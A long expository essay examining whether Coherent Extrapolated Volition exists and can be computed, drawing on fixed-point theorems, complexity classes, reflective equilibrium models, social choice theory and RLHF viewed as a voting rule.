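Under the reversing map, two versions of Ana stay exactly as far apart as they began, so Banach's theorem doesn't apply, but L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem of about 1911 does. It assumes that *r* is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in Ana's values make only small changes in what she concludes. If the possible values form a solid shape without holes, such as a line segment, a square or a cube with its boundary included, then *r* has at least one fixed point. This holds in any finite number of dimensions.

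When a single number from 0 to 1 describes Ana's values, reflection can't move her down from 0 or up from 1. The change *r*(*x*) − *x* is therefore at least zero at *x* = 0 and at most zero at *x* = 1. Because the change is continuous, it must equal zero at some *x* from 0 to 1, and that *x* is a fixed point.

The proof also gives a way to search for a fixed point, starting at the midpoint, 0.5. If reflection would move Ana up from there, a fixed point lies in the upper half, and if it would move her down, one lies in the lower half. Each further try halves the remaining interval in the same way, so ten tries narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original length, and twenty to less than a millionth. For the reversing map, the first try finds the fixed point, which is exactly 0.5.

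But Ana's own reflection never takes her from 0.2 to the map's fixed point. Her set is empty, because its members must be reachable from where she is. One could alter the map so that she moves only halfway towards what each round recommends. She would then get from 0.2 to 0.5 in one round. This would be a fair model of her if she distrusts her own swings of opinion and prefers to compromise between them, but otherwise whoever altered the map has chosen the answer for her.

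The polarising map has stable values at 0 and 1 and a precarious one at 0.5. Starting from 0.4, Ana moves to about 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. From 0.6, she moves toward 1 at the same rate. Near 0.5, each round increases her distance from 0.5 by about half, so she ends at 0 if she starts at 0.499 and at 1 if she starts at 0.501. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but it does not determine how many there are or which one she will approach.

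A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), one of his essays on metaethics, described a possible moral version of this. Under extrapolation, people might settle on making the typical life as long and healthy as possible, or on making life in their own group as much better than everybody else's as possible. The reader saw no mathematical reason to favour either. Another reader replied that someone with full information would know the life story of every person on the planet, and that knowing people so well tends to bring them into one's own group. If that's right, more knowledge changes the map so that the second endpoint disappears. This may be true of distant strangers, but feuds between brothers suggest that it isn't true of everyone.

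The jumping map has no fixed point. Ana concludes that only strangers matter if she starts below 0.5, and that only her family matters if she starts at 0.5 or above, so reflection always changes her value. The jump makes the map discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Someone who assumed it did and searched by repeatedly halving the interval would close in on 0.5 and might report that as her stable value, even though reflection would move her from 0.5 to 0.

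Replacing the jump with a very steep slope, so that *r* falls evenly from 1 at *x* = 0.499 to 0 at *x* = 0.501, makes the map continuous and gives it a fixed point at exactly 0.5. If Ana is off by only 0.0005, one round moves her a quarter of the way along the scale. Whether her set has a member can therefore depend on a difference between two maps that no realistic study of her could detect. Having a member would hardly matter to her, because she could not stay at the fixed point.

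### Values that are nearly stable

Since repetition only approaches a fixed point, a practical search has to stop when another round would change little. How close the stopping point is to a fixed point depends on the map. Suppose each round of reflection moves Ana up by 0.001 until she reaches 1, where she stays. At 0, she is nearly stable, since one round barely changes her. But the only fixed point is 1, which she reaches after a thousand barely noticeable rounds, and there she gives no weight to her family.

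Banach's condition rules this out if *q* is known. Ana's distance from the fixed point is at most the size of her latest change divided by 1 − *q*. If *q* = 0.5, a change of 0.001 puts her within 0.002 of it. If *q* = 0.999, she could be anywhere on the scale. Small recent changes are therefore weak evidence that she is nearly finished, unless we also know how quickly her disagreements with herself shrink.

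One could settle for near-stability and count a value as a member if a round of reflection changes it by no more than 0.001. Under the slow drift just described, every value from 0 to 1 would then qualify, which would be a strange description of someone whose reflection always takes her in the same direction.

Describing real values takes more than one number, and just 20 considerations with ten possible levels each have 10²⁰ combinations. Halving the interval no longer works, because in many dimensions a single try doesn't show which half contains a fixed point. In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved a limit on every method that learns about *r* only by trying values and seeing what comes out. In the worst case, the number of tries grows exponentially with both the number of dimensions and the number of digits of accuracy. If *r* involves simulating a person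 while she thinks, each try also takes a lot of computation.

A searcher who has the program that computes *r* can study it as well as run it, and might hope to do better. This version of the problem belongs to a class called PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Problems in this class can be pictured as a search through a huge network of one-way streets. Every junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. The searcher starts where one line begins. That line must also end somewhere, because there are only finitely many junctions and lines can't merge. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction, and the task is to find the end of a line. Following the line from its beginning always works, but if each junction has a label of 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ junctions, and the walk may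 pass through most of them.

PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into this form. Finding a nearly fixed point of a continuous map is among the hardest of them, in the sense that a fast general method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most specialists doubt that one exists. So Brouwer's theorem comes with a procedure for finding a nearly fixed point, but the procedure can be too slow to use. A single round of reflection shows whether a candidate is nearly fixed, but not whether a true fixed point lies nearby. Finding a point close to a true fixed point seems to be harder still.

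These results concern the worst case. Economists use similar methods to find prices at which supply equals demand, and often succeed with models of useful size. If Ana's reflection met Banach's condition with *q* = 0.5, each round would halve her distance from the fixed point whether she had one consideration or a thousand. How long the search takes therefore depends on how she changes her mind, which we know little about, and much less on how complicated her values are.

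### The order of the arguments

In all four maps, a round of reflection has a definite result. But the result may vary with mood, as Marcello objected, and it can also vary with the order in which Ana hears the arguments.

Suppose Ana gives strangers a weight of 0.4 and will consider two arguments. One is about what she owes her family, and it halves the weight she gives to strangers. The other is about how much strangers need, and it moves the weight halfway to 1. If she hears the argument about family first, the weight goes to 0.2 and then to 0.6. If she hears the argument about strangers first, it goes to 0.7 and then to 0.35. In both cases she starts from the same values and hears the same arguments. If she then reflects according to the polarising map, she ends up caring only about strangers in the first case and only about her family in the second.

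If she keeps alternating between the arguments, her opinion settles into a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, so it still depends on which one she heard last. Any fixed order of the arguments gives a map with a single fixed point. But the two arguments have no fixed point in common, since the one about family leaves only 0 unchanged and the one about strangers leaves only 1 unchanged.

Twenty arguments can be heard in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and there are far more than 20 arguments. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky takes what is right to depend partly on the arguments that would sway us if we heard them. He accepts that even someone who could print out the whole function would not have enough computing power to search all those arguments. He doesn't mind this in the essay because people can carry on arguing as they always have, but an AI that is supposed to act on the result can't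 do that.

His reply to Marcello, that the AI should act only where there is coherence, can also apply within one person. In the comments on the essay, he allows that one could extrapolate a single person "into a spread of outcomes and look for coherence in the spread". Elsewhere he suggests weighting the possible orders, perhaps by their length. With this approach, the searcher needs to find only the wishes that Ana has at nearly all of her endpoints, rather than her one true endpoint.

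That is much easier than going through every order. If one could simulate Ana faithfully, a thousand orders drawn at random would show what share of them lead to a given wish, usually to within about three percentage points, whether there were a million orders or 10¹⁸. Many of her wishes might pass by a wide margin. She might still want her tooth filled in every case, even if her views on strangers and family could end up at either extreme. But somebody must decide how likely each order should be before drawing any, and a different choice could change which wishes pass. A small sample would also tend to miss a rare sequence of arguments that leads her to a terrible conclusion. Missing it matters little if the machine acts only on common results, but a great deal if it acts on the result of a single order.

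Another defender of CEV thought that the objection no longer applies once Ana knows about it. Most people dislike the idea that their values depend on the order in which they heard things, so a well-informed Ana would keep reflecting until she found values that don't. This dislike gives her a reason to look for stable values, but it doesn't prove that they exist. If she knows that one order leads to 0.6 and the other to 0.35, she still has to decide how to respond. She could take the average, trust the argument that seems better on a second hearing, or decide that the question has no answer and leave it open. Which of these appeals to her may itself depend on what she has been reading.

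It may be better to stop extrapolating early. On this view, extrapolation is fairly stable under moderate increases in intelligence, knowledge and time, and becomes unpredictable only as these grow without limit. The polarising map behaves this way. After one round, Ana has moved from 0.4 to 0.352 or from 0.6 to 0.648, and someone who knew her would recognise either result. After ten rounds, she is at one of the extremes. Stopping early keeps small accidents from growing, but it returns values that further reflection would change, so they aren't fixed points. Someone also has to choose when to stop and defend that choice without appealing to what Ana would think later.

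Experiences raise the same difficulty as arguments. Asked about a father who wants to cut his daughter's genitals, Yudkowsky thought one should at least imagine the father knowing the other lives she could lead as fully as if he had lived them. He wanted an extrapolation to cover at least the distance between Archimedes and the modern world. He left open whether Archimedes, "alone in a spacesuit and thinking", would ever cover it. If he wouldn't, his endpoint depends on what others show him, and *r* has to specify what that is.

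### The best fit among a person's convictions

One can also look directly for the set of convictions that fits together best, without following Ana's reflection step by step. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt, 1998) turns this old philosophical idea into a computing problem. It starts with a collection of claims, connected by weighted links of support or conflict. The task is to sort the claims into accepted and rejected. A support link is satisfied if its two claims are both accepted or both rejected, and a conflict link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. The most coherent sorting has the greatest total weight of satisfied links.

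Suppose Ana is certain that farm animals suffer. This belief supports giving up meat (weight 2) and giving up leather (weight 1). She also thinks that anyone who gives up one should give up the other, which adds a supporting link between the two (weight 3).

| Ana accepts | Satisfied links | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up neither | meat and leather go together | 3 |
| Giving up meat only | suffering supports giving up meat | 2 |
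| Giving up leather only | suffering supports giving up leather | 1 |
| Giving up both | all three | 6 |

Ana's convictions would fit together best if she gave up both. But if she starts out accepting neither claim and reconsiders them one at a time, changing her mind about either one alone would make her convictions fit together less well. A method that accepts only improvements would therefore leave her where she started, with half the best score.

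A best sorting always exists because there are only finitely many sortings, so at least one must have the highest score. The proof assumes nothing about continuity, convergence, or how well Ana's convictions fit together. If she is drawn to three claims that each conflict equally with the other two, every sorting fails to satisfy at least one link, and six of the eight sortings tie for best. On this definition, even the most confused person has a most coherent set of convictions, so its existence is no evidence of the kind of coherence that CEV needs.

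Finding the most coherent sorting is hard. 100 claims can be sorted in about 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also solve thousands of well-known hard problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Even coherence problems that contain only conflicts are as hard as a known NP-hard problem, dividing a network into two parts so that the links between them have the greatest total weight.

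Fast approximations exist. The best guarantee that Thagard and Verbeurgt discuss is for a method that reaches, on average, at least about 88 per cent of the highest possible weight. That is impressive in engineering, where a slightly long delivery route is still usable. It is less reassuring for values, because two sortings can have almost the same total weight and disagree about nearly every claim, just as a nearly fixed point can lie far from a fixed one.

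Checking an answer is also harder here than for factors or fixed points. Anyone can add up the weights of a proposed sorting, but confirming that it is the best means showing that no other sorting has a higher total, and no quick way to do this is known either.

### Adjusting principles and judgements in turn

Philosophers often describe good moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for a state in which someone's general principles and her judgements about particular cases agree because she has adjusted each to fit the other. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, gives a precise model of both the state the thinker is aiming for and the process by which she tries to reach it, so we can compare the two.

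The model has a pool of *n* sentences and a set of arguments that connect them. Ana's commitments are the sentences she accepts or denies, and she may have no view on some. Her theory is a small set of principles, together with everything that follows from them. A pair of commitments and theory gets the score

*Z* = 0.35*A* + 0.55*S* + 0.10*F*

where the weights are the standard settings, and the three parts measure different virtues:

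- *A* is how well the theory accounts for her commitments. It equals 1 − (*d*/*n*)². Here *d* goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no view.
- *S* is how systematic the theory is. It equals 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)² for a theory with *k* principles that implies *m* sentences, including the principles themselves.
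- *F* is how faithful she has been to her original commitments. It equals 1 − (*g*/*n*)², where *g* is the number she has dropped or reversed.

The weights have moral consequences. With a pool of ten sentences, a theory of one principle scores about 0.034 higher than a theory of three principles if each theory implies eight sentences. Reversing three of Ana's original commitments lowers her score by only 0.009. On the standard settings, she therefore does better to abandon three convictions if this gives her a theory with two fewer principles and nothing else changes. People who care more about their convictions than about simplicity would want different weights, and could then have a different best state.

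The process starts from Ana's original commitments and chooses the theory that scores best given them. It then chooses the commitments that score best given that theory, and keeps alternating until neither changes. If several candidates tie, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. No step lowers the score, and there are only finitely many states, so the process must stop. In terms of the reflection map, one round is a change of theory followed by a change of commitments, and the process always reaches a fixed point. A living person might not reach one, because their thinking may not steadily improve any single score.

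The fixed point need not be the best state. Suppose Ana has five commitments in a pool of ten sentences. One commitment is a narrow principle that implies two of the others. The pool also contains a broad principle that she has never considered. It implies her other four commitments, contradicts the narrow principle, and has four further implications on which she has no view.

At the first step, the narrow principle doesn't explain two commitments and has one implication on which she has no view, that the broad principle is false. So *d* = 2.3. The broad principle contradicts one commitment, and with its four new implications there are five sentences on which she has no view, so *d* = 2.5. The process picks the narrow principle, then drops the two commitments it doesn't explain and stops, with a score of 0.996. Had she adopted the broad principle with all its implications, she would have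 lost only one original commitment and scored 0.999. She misses this result because an idea's unfamiliarity counts against it at the start, though it would not have lowered her final score. She can't move from the narrow principle to the broad one afterward because she would have to change her theory and her commitments together, and the process changes only one at a time.

The best state may not be unique either. In a smaller pool of seven sentences, sentences 1 and 2 are rival principles. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Ana begins by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two theories, one built on each principle, then tie at the first step, and the model chooses between them at random. If it chooses the first, she ends up accepting 1, 3, 4 and 5 and denying 2 and 6. If it chooses the second, she ends up accepting 2, 5, 6 and 7 and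 denying 1 and 4. Both states score 0.992, the highest score available. Marcello's objection applies here too, except that the outcome depends on a random choice instead of a mood. The only sentence she accepts in both states is 5, so a machine that acted only on what her possible endpoints share would have only that sentence to act on.

Andreas Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean simulated the process many times, using the original model and several variants, to see how often it misses the best state. It often ended at a state with the highest possible score, but not always, and the share depended on the variant. This is encouraging, but checking whether a run has succeeded requires computing the best state independently, which restricts such studies to small pools of sentences. If Ana may accept, deny or have no view on each sentence, ten sentences allow about 3.5 billion pairs of commitments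 and theory, before excluding the inconsistent ones. Twenty sentences allow about 10¹⁹. A person's moral outlook contains many more than twenty sentences. At that size the process would still stop somewhere, but nobody could tell by exhaustive comparison whether it had stopped at the best state.

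## Agreement among many people: existence and search

Even if the machine already knew every person's extrapolated volition in full, it would still have to find something to do on behalf of all of them. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one choice, has worked on this problem since the eighteenth century. Some of its results prove that no acceptable rule exists, while others prove that an answer always exists, and a few of those also give a fast way to find it.

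### When everybody must agree

On the most demanding reading of CEV, there is a single X that is the extrapolated volition of every living person. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of Holden Karnofsky's 2012 objections to the Singularity Institute stated the claim in this form and added a weaker one to fall back on. If *E*(*i*) is the set of wishes that person *i* would have after extrapolation, the members are the wishes that all *n* people share:

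*M*₅ = *E*(1) ∩ *E*(2) ∩ … ∩ *E*(*n*)

The machine would fulfil these wishes and otherwise interfere as little as possible. The participant expected them to include at least the wish that humanity continue to exist, because no order of arguments seemed likely to persuade people that wiping out life on Earth is good.

Critics pointed to a movement for voluntary human extinction and to religious believers who long for the world to end. The participant replied that the movement wants extinction only to prevent environmental damage and suffering, and that the believers would want something else if they knew the prophecy was false. One critic answered that such believers have already heard the arguments and rejected them. The participant was willing to leave out anyone whose values could not survive the truth, but doubted that any such people exist. If they do, leaving them out means the agreement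 is no longer unanimous.

A wish is excluded from *M*₅ if even one person lacks it. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of lacking a particular wish, the chance that everybody had it would be about 1 in 3,000. The search is simple when the volitions are known and finite. The machine starts with one person's list and strikes out whatever is missing from each other person's list. It has to check everyone, because even if 24 million people lacked a wish, a random sample of a thousand would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

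The participant also asked whether acting only on unanimous wishes would at least be safe, since the worst result seemed to be a machine that does nothing. Another commenter disagreed, because a faulty extrapolation could return a "unanimous" wish that nobody has, and the machine would act on it.

Requiring less than unanimity makes members easier to find, but someone has to choose how much agreement to require. If the threshold is too high, a small minority who think death is good for people could stop everyone else from living longer. If it is too low, 99 per cent of people might agree to kill the other 1 per cent for fun. The extrapolation can't be used to choose the threshold, because it needs one to run.

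### Majorities that go round in a circle

A simple majority, though a natural threshold, may give no answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have finished reflecting on what humanity should do with most of its resources. The options are to lengthen lives (*A*), restore wild nature (*B*) or settle other planets (*C*).

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | *A* | *B* | *C* |
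| Ben | *B* | *C* | *A* |
| Cara | *C* | *A* | *B* |

Ana and Cara prefer *A* to *B*, Ana and Ben prefer *B* to *C*, and Ben and Cara prefer *C* to *A*. Whichever option the machine picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. More reflection can't remove it, because each person's ranking is already consistent and final.

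Larger circles are worse because a larger share of voters can agree on an alternative to each candidate. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six voters and six candidates in which, for every candidate, five of the six voters prefer the same other candidate. With a million voters and a million candidates arranged in the same way, all but one voter would prefer the same other candidate.

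One might hope for a cleverer rule than majority voting. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which he first published in 1950 and put into its usual form in 1963, limits what such a rule can do. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, each of whom ranks all the options, possibly with ties. Then no rule that turns their rankings into a group ranking meets all four of these conditions:

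- For every possible combination of individual rankings, the group ranking is complete and transitive. It compares every pair, and if it places *x* at least as high as *y* and *y* at least as high as *z*, it places *x* at least as high as *z*.
- If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
- The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* and *y*, whatever they think of other options.
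- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer.

The theorem is about rules that must handle every possible population, so it doesn't prove that humanity in particular has no coherent volition. For example, if the options lie along a line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite on either side, majority voting produces no circles. People's extrapolated volitions might be this orderly, but whoever writes the rule has to do so before knowing whether they are.

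Allowing an incomplete ranking also helps little, although CEV doesn't need to rank everything, such as pizza toppings. John Weymark showed in 1984 that if the group ranking may leave pairs unranked and Arrow's first three conditions otherwise hold, some set of people decides by unanimous agreement, and each of them can block any strict ranking. If the rule treats everyone alike, that set must include everyone. Apart from ties, the rule is then unanimity again, and small minorities have the same power as before.

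Yudkowsky's filter avoids the theorem in another way, by taking into account how strongly people want things, which rankings leave out. But this requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes.

### Weights that exist but that nobody has named

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members'. Suppose each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy expected utility theory, so that a number *U*ᵢ(*x*) can represent how much person *i* values option *x*. Suppose the group's preferences among lotteries satisfy the theory too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ such that the group ranks options by

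*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody objects to.

The theorem starts from a group that already has preferences and shows that they must match some weighted sum of its members' utilities. It doesn't determine what the preferences or the weights should be. If Ana, Ben and Cara each have a utility of 1 for their first choice, 0.5 for their second and 0 for their third, equal weights give all three options a score of 1.5. If Ana's weight alone rises to 1.1, *A* scores 1.6, *B* 1.55 and *C* 1.5, so lengthening lives wins. The same increase for Ben alone makes *B* win, and for Cara alone it makes *C* win. All of these weights satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

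It is also unclear what equal weights would mean. Measuring Ana's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.1 instead of 0 to 1 has the same effect as raising her weight, and her choices among lotteries don't show which scale is right. The theorem proves that the weights exist but gives no way to find them. Once someone has fixed the scales and weights, finding the best option on a finite list takes only addition.

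The commenter who drew the distinction between existence and construction in 2013 ran into this problem a few lines later. Asked whether someone should kill for personal gain, the commenter replied that how to weigh one person's utility against another's was still an open problem, and perhaps the central one in ethics. The commenter hoped that studying people's social connections and effects on one another might settle the weights, and suggested preferring outcomes from which everyone gains. This suggestion helps when such outcomes exist and one of them is better for everybody than the rest. For Ana, Ben and Cara, each option is somebody's favourite, so switching from any option to another makes someone worse off.

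The assumption that the group should satisfy expected utility theory is also open to doubt. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when only one of two people can receive a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. Harsanyi's group can't strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes, because *W* gives a lottery the average score of its outcomes, which is never higher than the best of them.

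### A lottery that exists and can be found

Choosing by lottery also gets around Condorcet's paradox. Let the margin *m*(*x*, *y*) be the number of people who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery *p* gives each option a probability. It is a maximal lottery if its expected margin against every single option *y* is at least zero:

∑ₓ *p*(*x*) *m*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0

It then also has an expected margin of at least zero against any other lottery.

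Such a lottery always exists. Suppose two players each name an option, and the loser pays the winner the margin between the two options. One player's gain is the other's loss, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. Since the players are in identical positions, the theorem implies that each has a way of choosing at random that at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. That random choice is a maximal lottery.

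For Ana, Ben and Cara, the margins are 1 for *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of the three options.

- Against *A*, the expected margin is *c* − *b*, so *c* must be at least *b*.
- Against *B*, it is *a* − *c*, so *a* must be at least *c*.
- Against *C*, it is *b* − *a*, so *b* must be at least *a*.

Each of the three probabilities is at least as large as the next in the cycle, so they are all equal. The only maximal lottery therefore gives each option a probability of one third.

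The probabilities can be harder to guess. If four people rank the options like Ana, two like Ben and three like Cara, *A* beats *B* by 7 to 2, *B* beats *C* by 6 to 3 and *C* beats *A* by 5 to 4. The maximal lottery gives *A* a probability of 1/3, *B* 1/9 and *C* 5/9, so *C* gets the highest probability although more people put *A* first. An option that beats every other head to head gets a probability of 1.

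A maximal lottery always exists, and because the conditions on *p* are all linear, finding one is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options. Finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary game is as hard as the PPAD problems of the last section, but games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are an exception. Anyone can check a proposed lottery by computing one expected margin for each option.

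They do so because someone has already supplied a list of options short enough to write down, along with everyone's preferences between them. The result is also less satisfying after the draw than before it. If the lottery picks *A*, Ben and Cara still prefer *C*. People might accept this for a yearly decision, where the luck evens out, but it can't even out when a single draw permanently settles humanity's future.

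### A few winners instead of one

Instead of using a lottery, the group could choose several options. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine proposed looking for a Condorcet winning set. For each option outside such a set, fewer than half the voters prefer it to every member of the set. In the circle of three, any two options form a Condorcet winning set. For example, only Cara prefers *C* to both *A* and *B*.

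A simple method finds a fairly small winning set. Some option always beats or ties with at least half of the others, so one can add it to the set, remove the options it beats or ties with, and repeat with the rest. For a thousand options, this gives a set of at most ten. For the 10²⁸⁶ texts of 200 characters, it might give a set of about 950. Charikar and colleagues proved that six members are always enough, however many options and voters there are. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*, reduced this to five. Some elections need three, and according to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026), nobody knows whether the smallest number that is always enough is three, four or five.

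The proof that five suffice picks the set at random. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version:

1. Choose a number *t* between 0 and 1. There is a probability distribution *D* over the options for which no option is very popular. For any option *a*, at most a share 1 − *t* of voters would prefer *a* to a random draw from *D* with a probability above *t*.
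2. Draw *k* options independently from *D*. Say that a draw satisfies a voter if every option she likes better than it meets that high standard, being preferable in her eyes to a random draw with a probability above *t*. Each draw satisfies her with a probability of at least 1 − *t*, so all *k* fail to do so with a probability of at most *t*ᵏ.
3. On average, then, the draws leave at most a share *t*ᵏ of voters unsatisfied. At least one possible set must do as well as the average.
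4. Take that set and any outsider *a*. A voter who prefers *a* to the whole set is either unsatisfied or one of the few who rate *a* so highly. These voters make up at most 1 − *t* + *t*ᵏ of the total.

With *k* = 5 and *t* about 0.669, the total is about 46.5 per cent, which is less than half. With *k* = 4, the lowest possible total is about 52.8 per cent, so the same proof narrowly fails.

The third step shows that a good set exists but doesn't identify one. Someone who had *D* could find one by drawing five at random, counting votes to check whether the set wins, and drawing again if it doesn't. The same averages imply that each draw gives a winning set at least a fifth of the time. But the proof gets *D* from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, and gives no method for computing it.

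Since a winning set of at most five options exists, a computer can always find one by brute force, testing every set of five. A hundred options have about 75 million such sets, which is manageable, but a thousand have about 8 trillion. Charikar and colleagues note that this search takes only polynomial time, but they call this answer "somewhat unsatisfying" and would prefer a simple, intuitive algorithm. Finding the smallest winning set is harder in general, because deciding whether an election has one of a given size, for an arbitrary share of the voters, is NP-complete.

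Knowing more about the voters can improve the guarantee. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) shows that four options suffice if voters and options are points on a plane and each voter prefers the option nearer in a straight line. *MILP the Gap* (2026) proves the best bound that researchers have conjectured, but only for sets that contain nearly all the options, which is of little use when there are many options. Human values are unlikely to fit on a plane, though they may have some structure that would help.

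*Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) describes a more basic drawback of winning sets for CEV, which is that they can leave out a widely preferred compromise. Suppose humanity divides into five equal groups, each with its own favourite plan, and everyone's second choice is the same compromise. The five favourites form a winning set because nobody prefers the compromise to all five. Yet for each favourite, 80 per cent of people prefer the compromise to it. A machine looking for what people want in common should find that compromise. A winning set is a good shortlist, but a machine that can carry out only one plan still has to choose from it.

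### Voting rules in AI training

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, though these are present preferences about a model's responses, not extrapolated volitions. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to a voting rule. If there are unlimited comparisons and the second model can assign any score to any response, RLHF ranks responses by their Borda count, which measures how often people would prefer a response to a randomly chosen alternative.

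In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested what difference the rule makes. They invented five people, two of whom prefer red to green and green to blue, and three of whom prefer blue to red and red to green. Red has the highest Borda count, with 7 points against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although a majority put blue first. They generated 2,048 comparisons from these preferences and trained two copies of a small language model on them. The copy trained with RLHF nearly always answered red. The other was trained with a method that approximates maximal lotteries by having a model compete against itself, and it nearly always answered blue.

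Removing green from the comparisons made the RLHF model switch from red to blue, although nobody had changed their mind about either colour. When three people's preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour, while the other model gave each colour about a third of the time. The other model's trained behaviour therefore matches the computed lottery, at least for one question with three possible answers.

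Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard blue as the right answer in the first experiment, but this is less clear for CEV. Two of the five people put blue last, whereas nobody puts red last, and Yudkowsky's filter counts opposition more heavily than support. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, at the risk of blandness. They also point out that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others. When a model generates the options, the result may therefore depend on how many ways it phrases the same response.

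Pairwise comparisons may not contain the information that CEV needs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats preference learning as a function that takes the share of people who prefer each response in each pair and returns a probability for every response. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses in the order *A*, *B*, *C* and the other half in the order *C*, *B*, *A*. In a second population, half rank them *B*, *A*, *C* and half *C*, *A*, *B*. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so any such function returns the same probabilities for both. But the natural compromise, everyone's second choice, is *B* in the first population and *A* in the second.

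A lottery that does well on average against every alternative can serve some people badly. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that maximal lotteries used to compare language models can favour models that do very poorly on some tasks or for some groups of users. They propose choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result under plausible changes in whose preferences count. This protects groups that the designers think to include in those changes, but not necessarily each individual.

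### An answer that is terrible for someone

Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV on LessWrong, argues that a rule can have a definite answer that is far worse than extinction for some of the people it is supposed to serve. He mainly criticises a version of CEV in which delegates for each person's extrapolated volition negotiate in a kind of parliament. In his thought experiment, the delegates agree to create billions of places, each designed to hurt one heretic. He thinks that helping a group and helping the individuals in it are different goals, and that an individual is very vulnerable to a powerful AI whose goal is to hurt her.

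Under majority rule, a majority can punish a minority without negotiating. If 51 people out of 100 want above all to punish the other 49, punishment beats every alternative, and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

Requiring everyone's consent may not prevent it either. Suppose ten people out of a hundred are fanatics who want the other ninety punished and care about nothing else. If the hundred can't agree, a random draw picks one person to decide everything. A fanatic would choose a punishment of severity 100, and anyone else would choose none, so each of the ninety faces an expected severity of 10. Let a fanatic's satisfaction be the square root of the severity. The draw is then worth 1 to a fanatic on average, while a certain punishment of severity 4 is worth 2, so everyone prefers that punishment to the draw. The fanatics would refuse anything below severity 1, so every unanimous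 agreement includes some punishment.

The harm to the ninety comes from the fallback. If the machine did nothing when people disagreed, the ninety could safely refuse, but the minority who think death is good for people could then block longer lives for everyone else. A proof that an agreement exists is little help in judging how good the agreement is unless we also know what happens without it.

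One defender replied to Cederborg that any written version of CEV is only a provisional answer to what the machine should aim at. On this view, a version that isn't worth aiming at isn't a properly constructed CEV, and the machine should remain open to correction while people improve the definition. Cederborg compared this to a designer who blames every bad outcome of the parliament on faulty extrapolation and keeps building it. He argued that safeguards can fail, so it matters what the machine will aim at if they do. The defender's reply also makes existence harder to prove, because if only good outcomes count as CEV, showing that a rule always returns an answer no longer shows that a CEV exists.

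The defender also denied that a volition of humanity must put the group before the individual, since it could give people's values more weight within their own boundaries, much as homes and countries do now. Cederborg's own proposal, which is similar in spirit, would give each person meaningful influence over whether the machine adopts preferences that refer to her.

Protections of this kind can make the group's preferences circular again. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options, and the group also prefers whatever everyone prefers, some combinations of preferences leave no acceptable choice. In a version of his example, Ana and Ben have one copy of a scandalous novel. Ana would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than have Ben read it. Ben would most like Ana to read it, but would rather read it himself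 than have nobody read it. Each has the final say between reading it themselves and nobody reading it. So Ben reading it beats nobody reading it, and nobody reading it beats Ana reading it. But both prefer Ana reading it to Ben reading it, so every option loses to another.

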